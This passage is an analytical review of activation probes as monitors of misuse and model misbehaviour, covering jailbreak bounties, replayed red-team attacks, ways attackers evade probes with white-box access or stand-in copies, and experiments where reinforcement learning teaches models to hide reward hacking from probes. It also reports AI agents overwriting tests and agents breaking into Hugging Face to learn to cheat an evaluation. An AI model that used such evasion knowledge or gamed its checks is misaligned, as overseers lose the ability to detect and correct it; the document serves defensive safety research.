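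Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an undefended model gives. One attack, which took 30 hours to develop, qualified as a high-risk vulnerability, so it must have worked on six or seven of the eight. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is therefore true only if the term means an attack that works on all eight questions, rather than on most questions in a domain.

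The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made it more robust. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-monitor cascade, attackers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and there would be about a 48% chance of their finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These figures assume that queries are independent, but attackers build on their earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions before the last two campaigns.

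The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system used an eighth of the computation of the two-monitor cascade, and attackers did not break it more often. The improvement in refusals depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87% from the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%, but the version of the older design in the table refused only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the two-monitor cascade, neither of which used a probe, refused slightly less than the final system.

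A bounty programme can also miss attacks. No participant found an attack that got past the two-monitor cascade on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. No such attack was found on the final system either, but it was tested with only about a third as many queries.

Automation has since made hours of human effort a less useful measure. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system with the bounties that the company ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks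 to months. Anthropic does not say how much access the automated system had, so the result may not show what an ordinary user could do in two days. It does show that a program can quickly find flaws in a classifier that has withstood people for weeks.

### What an attack costs the attacker

An attack that gets past a monitor may still fail to produce a useful answer. Disguising a request takes up some of the model's effort, and the model may misunderstand the disguise or reason less well. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this cost as the share of useful performance lost when an attack succeeds:

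tax = (accuracy without the attack − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the attack

Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, under two attacks that had worked against the older safeguards. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second, which are relative drops of 56% and 34%. These percentages understate the loss because guessing scores 25% on the test's four-option questions. The model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

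If a monitor forces attackers to use attacks that reduce the model's performance this much, it provides some protection even when it misses them. But the loss shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 attacks to five Claude models on tests of biology and other sciences. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. A stronger model has less trouble following a complicated prompt and still has capacity left to answer the question.

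How much the attacks reduced performance also depended on the task. Across the models, the reduction was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent carrying out a longer task, some of the attacks reduced performance by 40% on average. Attackers may therefore still lose much of a model's performance if they want it to do extended work, but less if they want facts.

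Most of the 28 attacks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the loss of model performance they cause is partly a theoretical concern. The exception was an automated attack that needed only black-box access. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed exchange classifier and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on attacks making a model less capable. They give no separate figure for a probe, so their result does not show whether the first stage of the cascade would have caught the same prompts. The attack's success does mean that by May 2026 the January bounty results no longer described what a determined attacker could do.

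### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI's monitor for cyber misuse, the Iris Cyber Probe, is designed for agents that work through long tasks with software tools. A harmful request may come after hours of ordinary work, and its meaning may depend on something the user wrote much earlier, so Alfano and colleagues gave the probe a memory.

The probe reads one layer of the company's model Beam. For each token, it compresses 5,120 activation values into a vector x_t of 64 features and uses them to update a memory m_t of 128 numbers. The update follows a published design called minGRU:

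m_t = (1 − g_t)·m_{t−1} + g_t·c_t

The probe computes both the new content c_t and the gate g_t from x_t. For each of the 128 entries, a separate gate value between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old memory to replace. A final linear layer and a sigmoid turn m_t into a harm score.

Suppose one entry rises to 0.8 when the user makes a harmful request. If the next 50 tokens each have a gate of 0.01 and new content of 0, the entry decays to about 0.48, so the probe still has a record of the request. If the model then refuses and the gate rises to 0.9, the entry drops to about 0.05 and the alarm can stop. The computation per token doesn't increase with the length of the session.

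Alfano and colleagues label parts of a conversation separately to teach the probe which parts are harmful. A language model first divides each conversation into chunks, such as one request, one action or one explanation. For each chunk, it works through a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy. If it is unsure of an answer, it asks more specific questions or follows both answers. A chunk gets a label only if every set of answers it follows gives the same verdict. The remaining chunks stay in the conversation as context but don't directly affect the training loss.

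The researchers compared two probes that differed only in their training labels. They measured AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. The probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests, while the one trained on a single label per session scored 0.641. The session-label probe was slightly better at deciding whether a whole session contained harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947. Chunk labels are therefore most useful to a provider that wants to interrupt a session at the right moment.

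### How the probe compared with text monitors

Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On test data, the Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the text monitor Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. Most of the probe's false alarms came from sessions that contained harm elsewhere, and in sessions with no harm it flagged only 0.8% of chunks. Some of the false alarms may be labelling errors, because the researchers read a sample of them and many appeared to be harmful.

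Counting whole sessions removes most of the gap. The probe detected 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%, with similar false-alarm rates of 5.4% and 5.9%. A provider that only needs to know which accounts to investigate would gain little accuracy from the probe at this setting. But with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, the probe detected 80.2% of harmful sessions, compared with 64.9% for Kimi K3.

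The comparison favoured the probe, which had been trained on more than a million chunks labelled by the same process that produced the test labels. The text monitors were general-purpose models that read a written policy and gave a score in a single call. A text monitor fine-tuned on the probe's training labels might do better.

The text monitors did better than the probe on isolated requests, which differ from the probe's training data. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and wrongly flagged 2.9%. All three text monitors in the study ranked requests better than the probe at false-positive rates below 10%. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 classified each session as a whole while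 the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

The probe slows serving only a little, but by more than its arithmetic alone would, because the system holds back each token until its score arrives. Keeping the loss of output to the 0.6% mentioned earlier requires an extra graphics processor beside the four that run Beam, so output per processor falls by about 20%. If the probe shares one of the four instead, output falls by 4.8% with 64 users at once, and the typical wait for the first token rises from 288 to 385 milliseconds, a delay most users would hardly notice.

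### Replaying successful attacks on Beam

To test the Iris probe against attacks, Alfano and colleagues used records from an automated red-teaming agent built by the security company Gray Swan. The agent had tried to make Beam carry out 88 harmful behaviours. It adapted to Beam's replies and succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. The researchers then replayed the recorded sessions through Beam with the probe switched on.

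The probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. It missed the other 87, and counting only those as successes reduces the success rate to 0.56%. The agent needed about 12 attempts for each success, and would have needed about 178 for each success that the probe missed.

The results look less reassuring when counted by behaviour. Before monitoring, the agent found at least one working attack for 77 of the 88 behaviours. For 16 of those 77, at least one of the attacks also got past the probe. An attacker needs only one working method to get a particular result, so a persistent attacker could still elicit about a fifth of those 77 behaviours.

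The agent never saw the probe or learned which attempts would have raised an alarm, so it had no reason to avoid whatever the probe detects. Its 87 unflagged successes got past the probe by luck. The replay therefore measures how well the probe would have worked when first deployed, before anyone had adapted to it. An agent that could see which attempts were blocked would probably achieve more unflagged successes, but the replay can't show how many more.

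### When the attacker can see the probe

Defenders do much worse when an attacker can use the probe's scores. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that attackers with white-box access evaded activation monitors even after defenders had retrained the monitors on earlier attacks. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two fixed kinds but only 65% of attacks selected for their low scores on that probe, and 30% of these selected attacks succeeded. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a monitor that withstood a fixed attack but failed against a white-box attacker who adapted to it.

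Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text monitors because an attacker can trick a model's output but "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". This is plausible when the attacker can only send prompts, and the results of the replayed exchanges are consistent with it. It does not hold when the attacker can compute the activations and measure how each change affects them. A linear probe gives such an attacker a clear target because it is simple.

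A text monitor has a similar weakness if the attacker has a copy, so these failures are not a reason to prefer one. The failures do mean that a probe's protection depends on denying attackers access to its scores, which a provider can do in several ways.

### How much secrecy helps

If a hosted model's weights are private, a user learns at most whether the system blocked a request, and not even that if the provider silently flags conversations for later review. But silent flagging doesn't stop the model from giving a harmful answer.

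Keeping a probe secret gives less protection when the model is public. Beam's weights, for example, have been available for download since October 16, 2026, according to Turing Post. Anyone with enough hardware can compute its activations, even without the Iris probe. They could also run Beam without any monitor, so the greater danger is that one well-equipped attacker finds a way to evade the probe and shares it with users of the hosted version.

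Aremu and colleagues tested an attacker who has the base model and knows how the provider builds its monitor, but can't see or query the monitor itself. When the attacker practised on a stand-in probe, the share of harmful replies that escaped the provider's real probe rose from 75% to 93%. Two probes trained for the same purpose on the same model tend to find nearly the same direction, so replies that evade the copy are likely to evade the original too. Probes need little training data, which is convenient for defenders but also makes it easy for attackers to train a copy.

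Their solution is to make the direction itself unpredictable. The provider uses a secret key to draw a random direction k for each monitored layer, and then fine-tunes the model so that its activations move towards k when it writes something harmful and away from k otherwise. For each token, the training loss is

KL − λ·r·c for harmful replies, and KL + λ·r·c for harmless ones

where c is the cosine similarity between the activation and k, summed over the layers. The factor r rises from 0 to 1 over the harmful part of a reply, because harm usually becomes more explicit as the reply goes on. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, which keeps its ordinary behaviour stable, and λ sets the balance. In service, the monitor averages c over the reply, with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm above a threshold.

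An attacker can build the same kind of monitor but can't guess the defender's key, which is a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. Two such directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Attacks developed against one key evaded a monitor with a different key 37% of the time on average, and developing them against four keys at once did not raise this rate.

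The keyed monitor's advantage is smaller than the difference between 93% and 37%, because an attacker can choose the better method, and the same type of attack made without any knowledge of the monitor escaped it 68% of the time. The fairer comparison is therefore 93% with 68%. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on some mathematics and coding tests by one to two percentage points. Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the monitor, and an attacker who learned the key would regain the full advantage.

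### Rate limits, account bans and retraining

When a system blocks requests visibly, an attacker learns a little from each attempt about where the threshold lies. Rate limits slow this search and account bans make it more expensive. Suppose a provider reviews any account with five flags. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 messages to a system that flags 0.05% of them would get 0.5 flags on average, and about one such user in 6,000 would reach five by chance. An attacker whose search produces 10,000 flagged attempts would use up 2,000 accounts, at five flags each.

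In practice, flags are less evenly spread than this example assumes. A biologist or a security researcher may be flagged several times in a week, so the provider needs people or a stronger monitor to check accounts before it closes them. Bans also don't stop an attacker who searches for a working prompt on a private copy of a public model and sends only the finished prompt to the hosted one. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the search.

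Most published tests leave these measures out. Participants in Anthropic's bounty could send large numbers of harmful prompts without losing access, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users. But they had limited time, and many may have lacked the automated tools that outside experts used. The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries is therefore a rough guide to what real attackers would find.

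After retraining, a user who can only send text has to start searching for weaknesses again, although the white-box results show that retraining does not remove them all. The provider can also look for weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic can run its automated red-teaming system on a new classifier before release. It has also given early access to government teams from the American and British institutes, which tested its systems at several stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company leaves some details of its current protections out of the public version of its roadmap, partly to keep them from attackers.

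Retraining a probe after an attack helps more when the harm builds up over many uses. If someone uses a model to write spam, the provider can train the probe on the early messages and block later ones. Retraining can't prevent the harm from a single serious failure, such as the model giving someone working instructions for a weapon.

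## Experiments that train a model against a probe

Besides retraining a probe to suit the model, a developer can train the model against the probe by lowering the reward whenever the probe fires. This could prevent bad behaviour instead of only catching it, but a low score may no longer mean that the model is behaving well. Monitoring alone doesn't affect the model's weights, so it leaves the probe's blind spots unchanged. But once the score is part of training, any change that lowers it is reinforced, whether or not the bad behaviour stops.

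In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The probe penalty described earlier then becomes a deduction from the reward:

total reward = R − λp

R is now the reward for the task, p is the probe's score from 0 to 1, and λ is again the weight of the penalty. Suppose cheating on a coding task earns a task reward of 1, while honest work earns 0.5 on average because it often fails. If λ is 1 and the probe gives cheating a score of 0.9, cheating earns 0.1 in total, so training favours honest work. But if the model happens to find a form of cheating that scores only 0.2, that form earns 0.8 and training favours it.

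### How a low score can mislead

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) recounts experiments from 2025 in which models learned to evade some probes under reinforcement learning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, distinguish two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the model misbehaves in ways that the probe already missed before training. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the probe no longer detects behaviour it used to detect. The researchers tell the two apart by also running the trained model's answers through the original model and scoring those activations.

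| What training did | Actual rate of the behaviour | Probe score on the trained model | Probe score when the original model rereads the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the behaviour | Low | Low | Low |
| Taught semantic evasion | High | Low | Low |
| Taught representation evasion | High | Low | High |

The score on the trained model is low in every row, so a developer also needs an independent measure of the behaviour, such as hidden tests for code.

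Which outcome training produces depends partly on how the score enters it. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes the text y, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts, which Fel and colleagues write out in a more general form:

∇E[p] = E[p·∇log π(y)] + E[∇p]

The first part makes high-scoring texts less likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. Training includes the second part only if the developer backpropagates through the probe instead of treating the score as a plain number. The activations still change without it, because the same weights produce both the activations and the text. Computing the score on a frozen copy of the original model rules out representation evasion, because training can then lower the score only by changing what the model writes.

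### Probes as the only safety signal

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used probes as the only safety signal in training. They trained two models to be less harmful: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no safety mechanism of its own, and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. They also trained the reasoning model Qwen3 14B to be more honest.

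Each probe scores a token's activation h as

z(h) = w·φ(h) + b

and flags it if the score is above zero. A linear probe uses the activation itself, so φ(h) = h. A non-linear one uses φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where E and e are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows a curved boundary between harmful and harmless activations. The researchers used either one probe or 16 at a layer. With 16, a token counts as harmful if any of them fires, so the harmless activations are those inside a region with up to 16 sides, which the paper calls a polytope.

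Libon and colleagues fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, giving each token the label of its answer. A single probe has to put each token on the correct side of its boundary by a margin of 1. In the set of 16, every probe has to classify a harmless token as harmless, but only one assigned probe has to classify a harmful token as harmful, so the probes can specialise.

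At each step of training, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the loss is

L = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β·KL

where T is the number of tokens in the answers and z_k is the score from probe k. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one that scores −1.2 adds nothing. The KL term, with weight β, limits drift on ordinary instructions, as it did in the keyed monitor described earlier. Training ran for 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and it backpropagated through the probes.

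When the probes stayed frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had all shifted in the same direction. Suppose harmful tokens score 1 on average and harmless ones −1. If training lowers every score by 2.5, the averages become −1.5 and −3.5, and the probe flags almost nothing. The gap between the averages is still 2, so the model distinguishes harmful tokens from harmless ones as well as before. A provider could fix a pure shift like this by moving the threshold, but would notice the problem only by checking the probe against labelled examples.

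Libon and colleagues got much better results, with a substantial fall in harmfulness, when they updated the probes after every step. To do this, they ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the current model and continued fitting the probes on the new activations. The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. Fitting new probes from scratch at each step worked about as well, and the number of probes made little difference in tests on Mistral.

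The researchers tested honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. With so few prompts, the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

### What the training cost and what it left detectable

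The harmfulness training did not teach the models to refuse. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally flavourful dish and gave a recipe. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. These answers are safer than harmful ones, but a provider would probably not want to show them to customers. After the honesty training, by contrast, answers stayed coherent and often challenged the prompt's false premise.

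Libon and colleagues measured general ability as the average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. From each run they chose the least harmful or most honest checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original average. On the knowledge test, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.53 for Mistral and rose from 0.61 to 0.62 for Llama. The test had only 285 questions, so chance could explain changes this small. The loss of general ability appears small, but these tests don't measure broken answers to harmful prompts.

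New linear probes still detected both properties after training. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The result also held on other datasets, where AUROC changed by −0.06 to +0.02.

This is good evidence that the training did not erase the concepts, but weaker evidence that a monitor would work. In the main test, the model read answers from an existing dataset, so we don't know whether a probe would catch the harmful answers the trained model still writes itself. An AUROC of 0.88 is also low for a monitor. If the scores for each class are bell-shaped with equal spread, it corresponds to a recall of only about 25% at a 1% false-positive rate. A fresh probe also did equally well on the models that had evaded a frozen one, so its success doesn't show that the behaviour has improved.

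By training against updated probes, a developer could release open-weight models that withstand the most common edit, which is removing the refusal direction. This edit raised the harmfulness score of standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. It changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07, probably because these models rarely relied on refusing. Someone with the weights could still try other changes, and Libon and colleagues caution that none of their attack tests adapted to the new training.

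Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with a different remedy, using a difference-of-means direction on a frozen copy of the original model and treating its score as a reward. At the same level of general ability, this produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes did, and it kept the trained model easier to monitor. The problem with Libon and colleagues' frozen probes was therefore that they read a changing model while training backpropagated through them, not that the probes stayed the same.

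### When training produces honesty and when it produces concealment

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, maps what happens when models are trained against deception probes. According to the summary in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, the outcome depends jointly on detector strength, regularisation and training pressure. Regularisation here includes penalties, such as the KL term above, that keep a model close to its starting point. Other experiments from 2026 report quantitative results, mostly for reward hacking.

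Backpropagating through a probe is riskier than using its score to reduce the reward. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a linear probe kept reward hacking near zero in all three training runs when its score was used only to reduce the reward. When the researchers put the same probe into the loss, it eventually failed in all three runs. By step 720, every monitor in the loss missed example hacks at its original threshold, even in runs where the model rarely hacked.

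Using the probe's score only as a reward can still fail. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, with ten runs for each set-up. With an ordinary probe penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The model first learned semantic evasion and then, once hacking was common, representation evasion. Wong and colleagues note that this contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas*, because a reward penalty alone was enough to cause representation evasion. Until researchers resolve this conflict, a provider shouldn't assume that a probe is safe just because no gradients pass through it.

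The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than its average accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors whose errors were random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. If the penalty for being flagged is also 3, hacking under a 90% accurate monitor earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. Honest work, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, including penalties for false alarms. Hacking therefore earns less than honest work, and the model can't improve its odds of evading a monitor whose errors are random. A real probe's errors follow a pattern, so training can concentrate on the hacks that the probe misses.

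Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking, while strong ones encouraged evasion. In the harshest set-up, where the penalty had double weight and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Easier problems helped because honest work earned more reward on them. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

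Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This prevented representation evasion but not semantic evasion. In a medical chat task, where the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, they combined screening with a more sensitive threshold and easier problems. The rate of such agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and performance fell by 1.2. In a biography-writing task, similar changes reduced hacking by only 9 points. The probe for that task had a recall of 68% on its own training data but only about 30% on the fabrications that emerged while the language model was being trained.

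The design of the probe can also decide the outcome. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two probes fitted on the same labels, each used as a penalty when training Qwen3 8B on coding problems. After 260 to 360 steps with a penalty strength of λ = 1, models trained against the paper's own probe cheated in 0.0% of attempts and passed honestly in 21.3%. Models trained against the other probe cheated in 50.9% and passed honestly in 12.5%. But at λ = 0.5, the paper's own probe did worse than the other, so a provider has to choose the probe and the penalty strength together.

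### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models on three agent benchmarks. Its broad definition includes copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, so these figures don't mean that the models broke into something in most attempts.

Goodfire's researchers found the signal's direction by taking a difference of mean activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what it represents, they looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general, rather than something specific to code. The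 company reports that its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data.

The September announcement proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. Research was still under way on whether they could stop a model from learning to cheat. Goodfire had earlier built probes that classify factual claims as true or false, to reduce fabrication. In November, Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, reported that penalising a probe's score in reinforcement learning suppressed reward hacking without reducing honest performance, and that the effect extended to another task. When gradients were allowed through the probe, hacking stayed low but the probe became a much worse monitor. A newly fitted linear probe still worked.

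Using these probes to find and fix faulty tasks may be safer than training a model against them. If a probe shows that a model is exploiting a broken test, the developer can fix the test. This makes honest work the better strategy without rewarding the model for a low probe score.

### Can one probe do both jobs?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues against training on the tools used for oversight in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He quotes OpenAI's advice against "applying strong optimization pressure directly" to the written reasoning of its most capable models. OpenAI had found that such pressure can improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour, and can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an approach to internal monitoring that uses activation probes as a first layer and includes monitoring agents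 "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". The earlier advice concerns written reasoning, but the logic also applies to probes, because a monitor is more trustworthy if its score has never affected the reward.

The 2026 experiments show that a provider can't assume a probe used in training will still work as a monitor afterwards, though they don't support a complete ban on training with probes. Fel and colleagues tested this while training OLMo 3 7B on pairs of better and worse answers, using a penalty that reduced how much the model's preferences relied on a direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while that of a refitted linear probe stayed perfect. Even this small drop would lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate from about 73% to 41% if the scores followed a bell curve.

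Fel and colleagues recommend that a developer first test the original probe, then refit a linear probe at the same layer, then a non-linear one, then try another layer and finally a separate model. When the researchers applied a standard method for erasing a concept to one layer of an image model, a refitted linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. The performance of linear probes also recovered within two layers. A concept may therefore still be present in the model when the original probe, or even a refitted one, stops working.

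### Holding some probes back

A developer could train against some probes and keep others only for checking the result. In a *hacktrace* experiment that supports this idea, the researchers penalised cheating with a simple word-frequency classifier. By step 240, the classifier's AUROC on the model's passing answers had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually ranked cheating as less suspicious than honest work, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing answers. An activation probe not used in that training flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

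This test favoured the held-back monitor, because it read activations while the monitor used in training read only words. Similar monitors tend to fail together. When Wong and colleagues trained against a language model acting as a judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges, which had the same instructions but played no part in training, fell by 30% to 34%. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* also cites earlier findings that evasion can carry over to unseen probes. A stand-in probe was enough to help attackers evade the original, so holding back a near-copy of the training probe would add little. A held-back probe should use different examples, read a different layer, or run on a frozen copy of the model.

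The usefulness of a held-back probe also depends on what the developer does when it raises an alarm. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a model that conceals bad behaviour, and the probe catches 90% of these models and passes all good ones. Of 100 runs, 10 good models and 9 bad ones would pass. A developer who kept repeating the training until a model passed would therefore end up with a bad one 47% of the time, even though the probe was not used in training. If the developer instead repaired the task or the penalty after the first alarm, and only 10% of the new runs went wrong, about 1% of the models that passed would be bad.

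## Reports from hosted and downloaded models

Besides choosing whether to train against a probe, a provider has to decide which traffic to run the probe on and what to do after an alarm. Several companies have described how they do this for hosted models. People run downloaded models on their own hardware, where no provider can monitor them, so the evidence about these models is mainly counts of models with their safeguards removed.

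### Probes as the first of several layers

Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini and Anthropic's on Claude look for misuse by users, not misconduct by the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that both companies arrived at the same basic design, in which a probe reads everything and a language model checks what the probe flags.

OpenAI uses probes for that second purpose. In July 2026, hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share open-weight models. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. In October, OpenAI described how it monitors its models' activity inside the company so that staff can intervene before an incident escalates.

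Activation probes are "Layer 0" of this system. The later layers are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The order suggests a long cascade, which would suit the detection of misconduct by agents, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and a break-in in another. If an agent opens a file of passwords, a probe may detect the action, but somebody has to check the task to know whether the agent had permission.

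OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red-teamers attack them, and audits current internal traffic. Tests on recorded incidents can show only whether the monitors would catch known kinds of misconduct. An audit can also find unexpected kinds if it includes activity the monitors did not flag.

If OpenAI reported very few incidents, we couldn't tell how much the probes had contributed, because monitoring is only one of several defences described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment before and during internal use, and adds safeguards for outside users that block requests.

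Companies also choose what to publish about their own monitors, and they have little reason to advertise failures. OpenAI has taken a step towards outside checks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work on site, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The rules on conflicts matter particularly for Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models' internals and so benefits if people think that probes work. The assessors would help most by publishing a miss rate that they measured themselves on ordinary internal traffic.

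### What a cheap first stage saves

A monitoring system can require a lot of computation even when its probes add little. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports 20% extra computation for OpenAI's expanded monitoring during development. If OpenAI's probes add only about 0.1%, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use for illustration, nearly all of the extra computation goes to the later stages of monitoring.

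The cost formula for cascades given earlier shows when replacing the first stage with a probe is worthwhile. With c₁ and c₂ for the costs of the two stages and p for the share of exchanges that reaches the second, it is

c₁ + p·c₂

Suppose the first stage is a small text monitor that uses 1/3 of a unit of compute per exchange, and it passes 10% of exchanges to a second stage, a large text monitor that uses 1 unit. The average compute per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it because it reads every exchange. Replacing the small monitor with a probe that uses almost no compute lowers the average to about 0.10 units. Cunningham and colleagues found an even larger reduction, about eightfold, when they made this change.

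Once the first stage is nearly free, the cost depends almost entirely on p. If the provider's traffic changes and the first stage flags 30% of exchanges instead of 10%, the cost of the probe-based cascade triples to 0.30, while the cost of the cascade with two text monitors rises by less than half, to 0.63. The probe-based cascade is still cheaper, but its cost is harder to predict.

A provider could also use the saving to improve detection. With the same budget as the two text monitors (0.43), it could run a probe first and send 43% of all exchanges to the large monitor instead of 10%. The probe would then have to rule out only the safest-looking 57%, which is much easier than picking out the most suspicious tenth.

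### What a second stage does to the errors

The second stage removes false alarms, but it also clears some harmful cases that the first stage caught. Anthropic's figures show the size of this effect in a text-based system that checks AI agents' actions with a fast filter, followed by a slower and more thorough check.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from real traffic, wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
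| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared about one in nine of the real oversteps that reached it, though that fraction is uncertain because there were only 52 cases. On the synthetic leaks it cleared about one in 25. A cascade with a probe in front has the same trade-off, because a harmful case must score high at both stages before anyone acts on it. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision, as Cunningham and colleagues do, can reduce this problem.

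Anthropic's system also has an advantage that is hard to reproduce with a probe. It removes the agent's own messages before the text monitor reads the record, so that the agent can't persuade the monitor that an action was justified. The provider can't simply remove those messages from what a probe reads, because the agent computes each activation from everything it has processed so far. To exclude them, the provider would have to run the edited record through the model again, which would use up much of the saving from using a probe.

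### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which is very low compared with the tests described so far. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the exchanges it flags are harmful.

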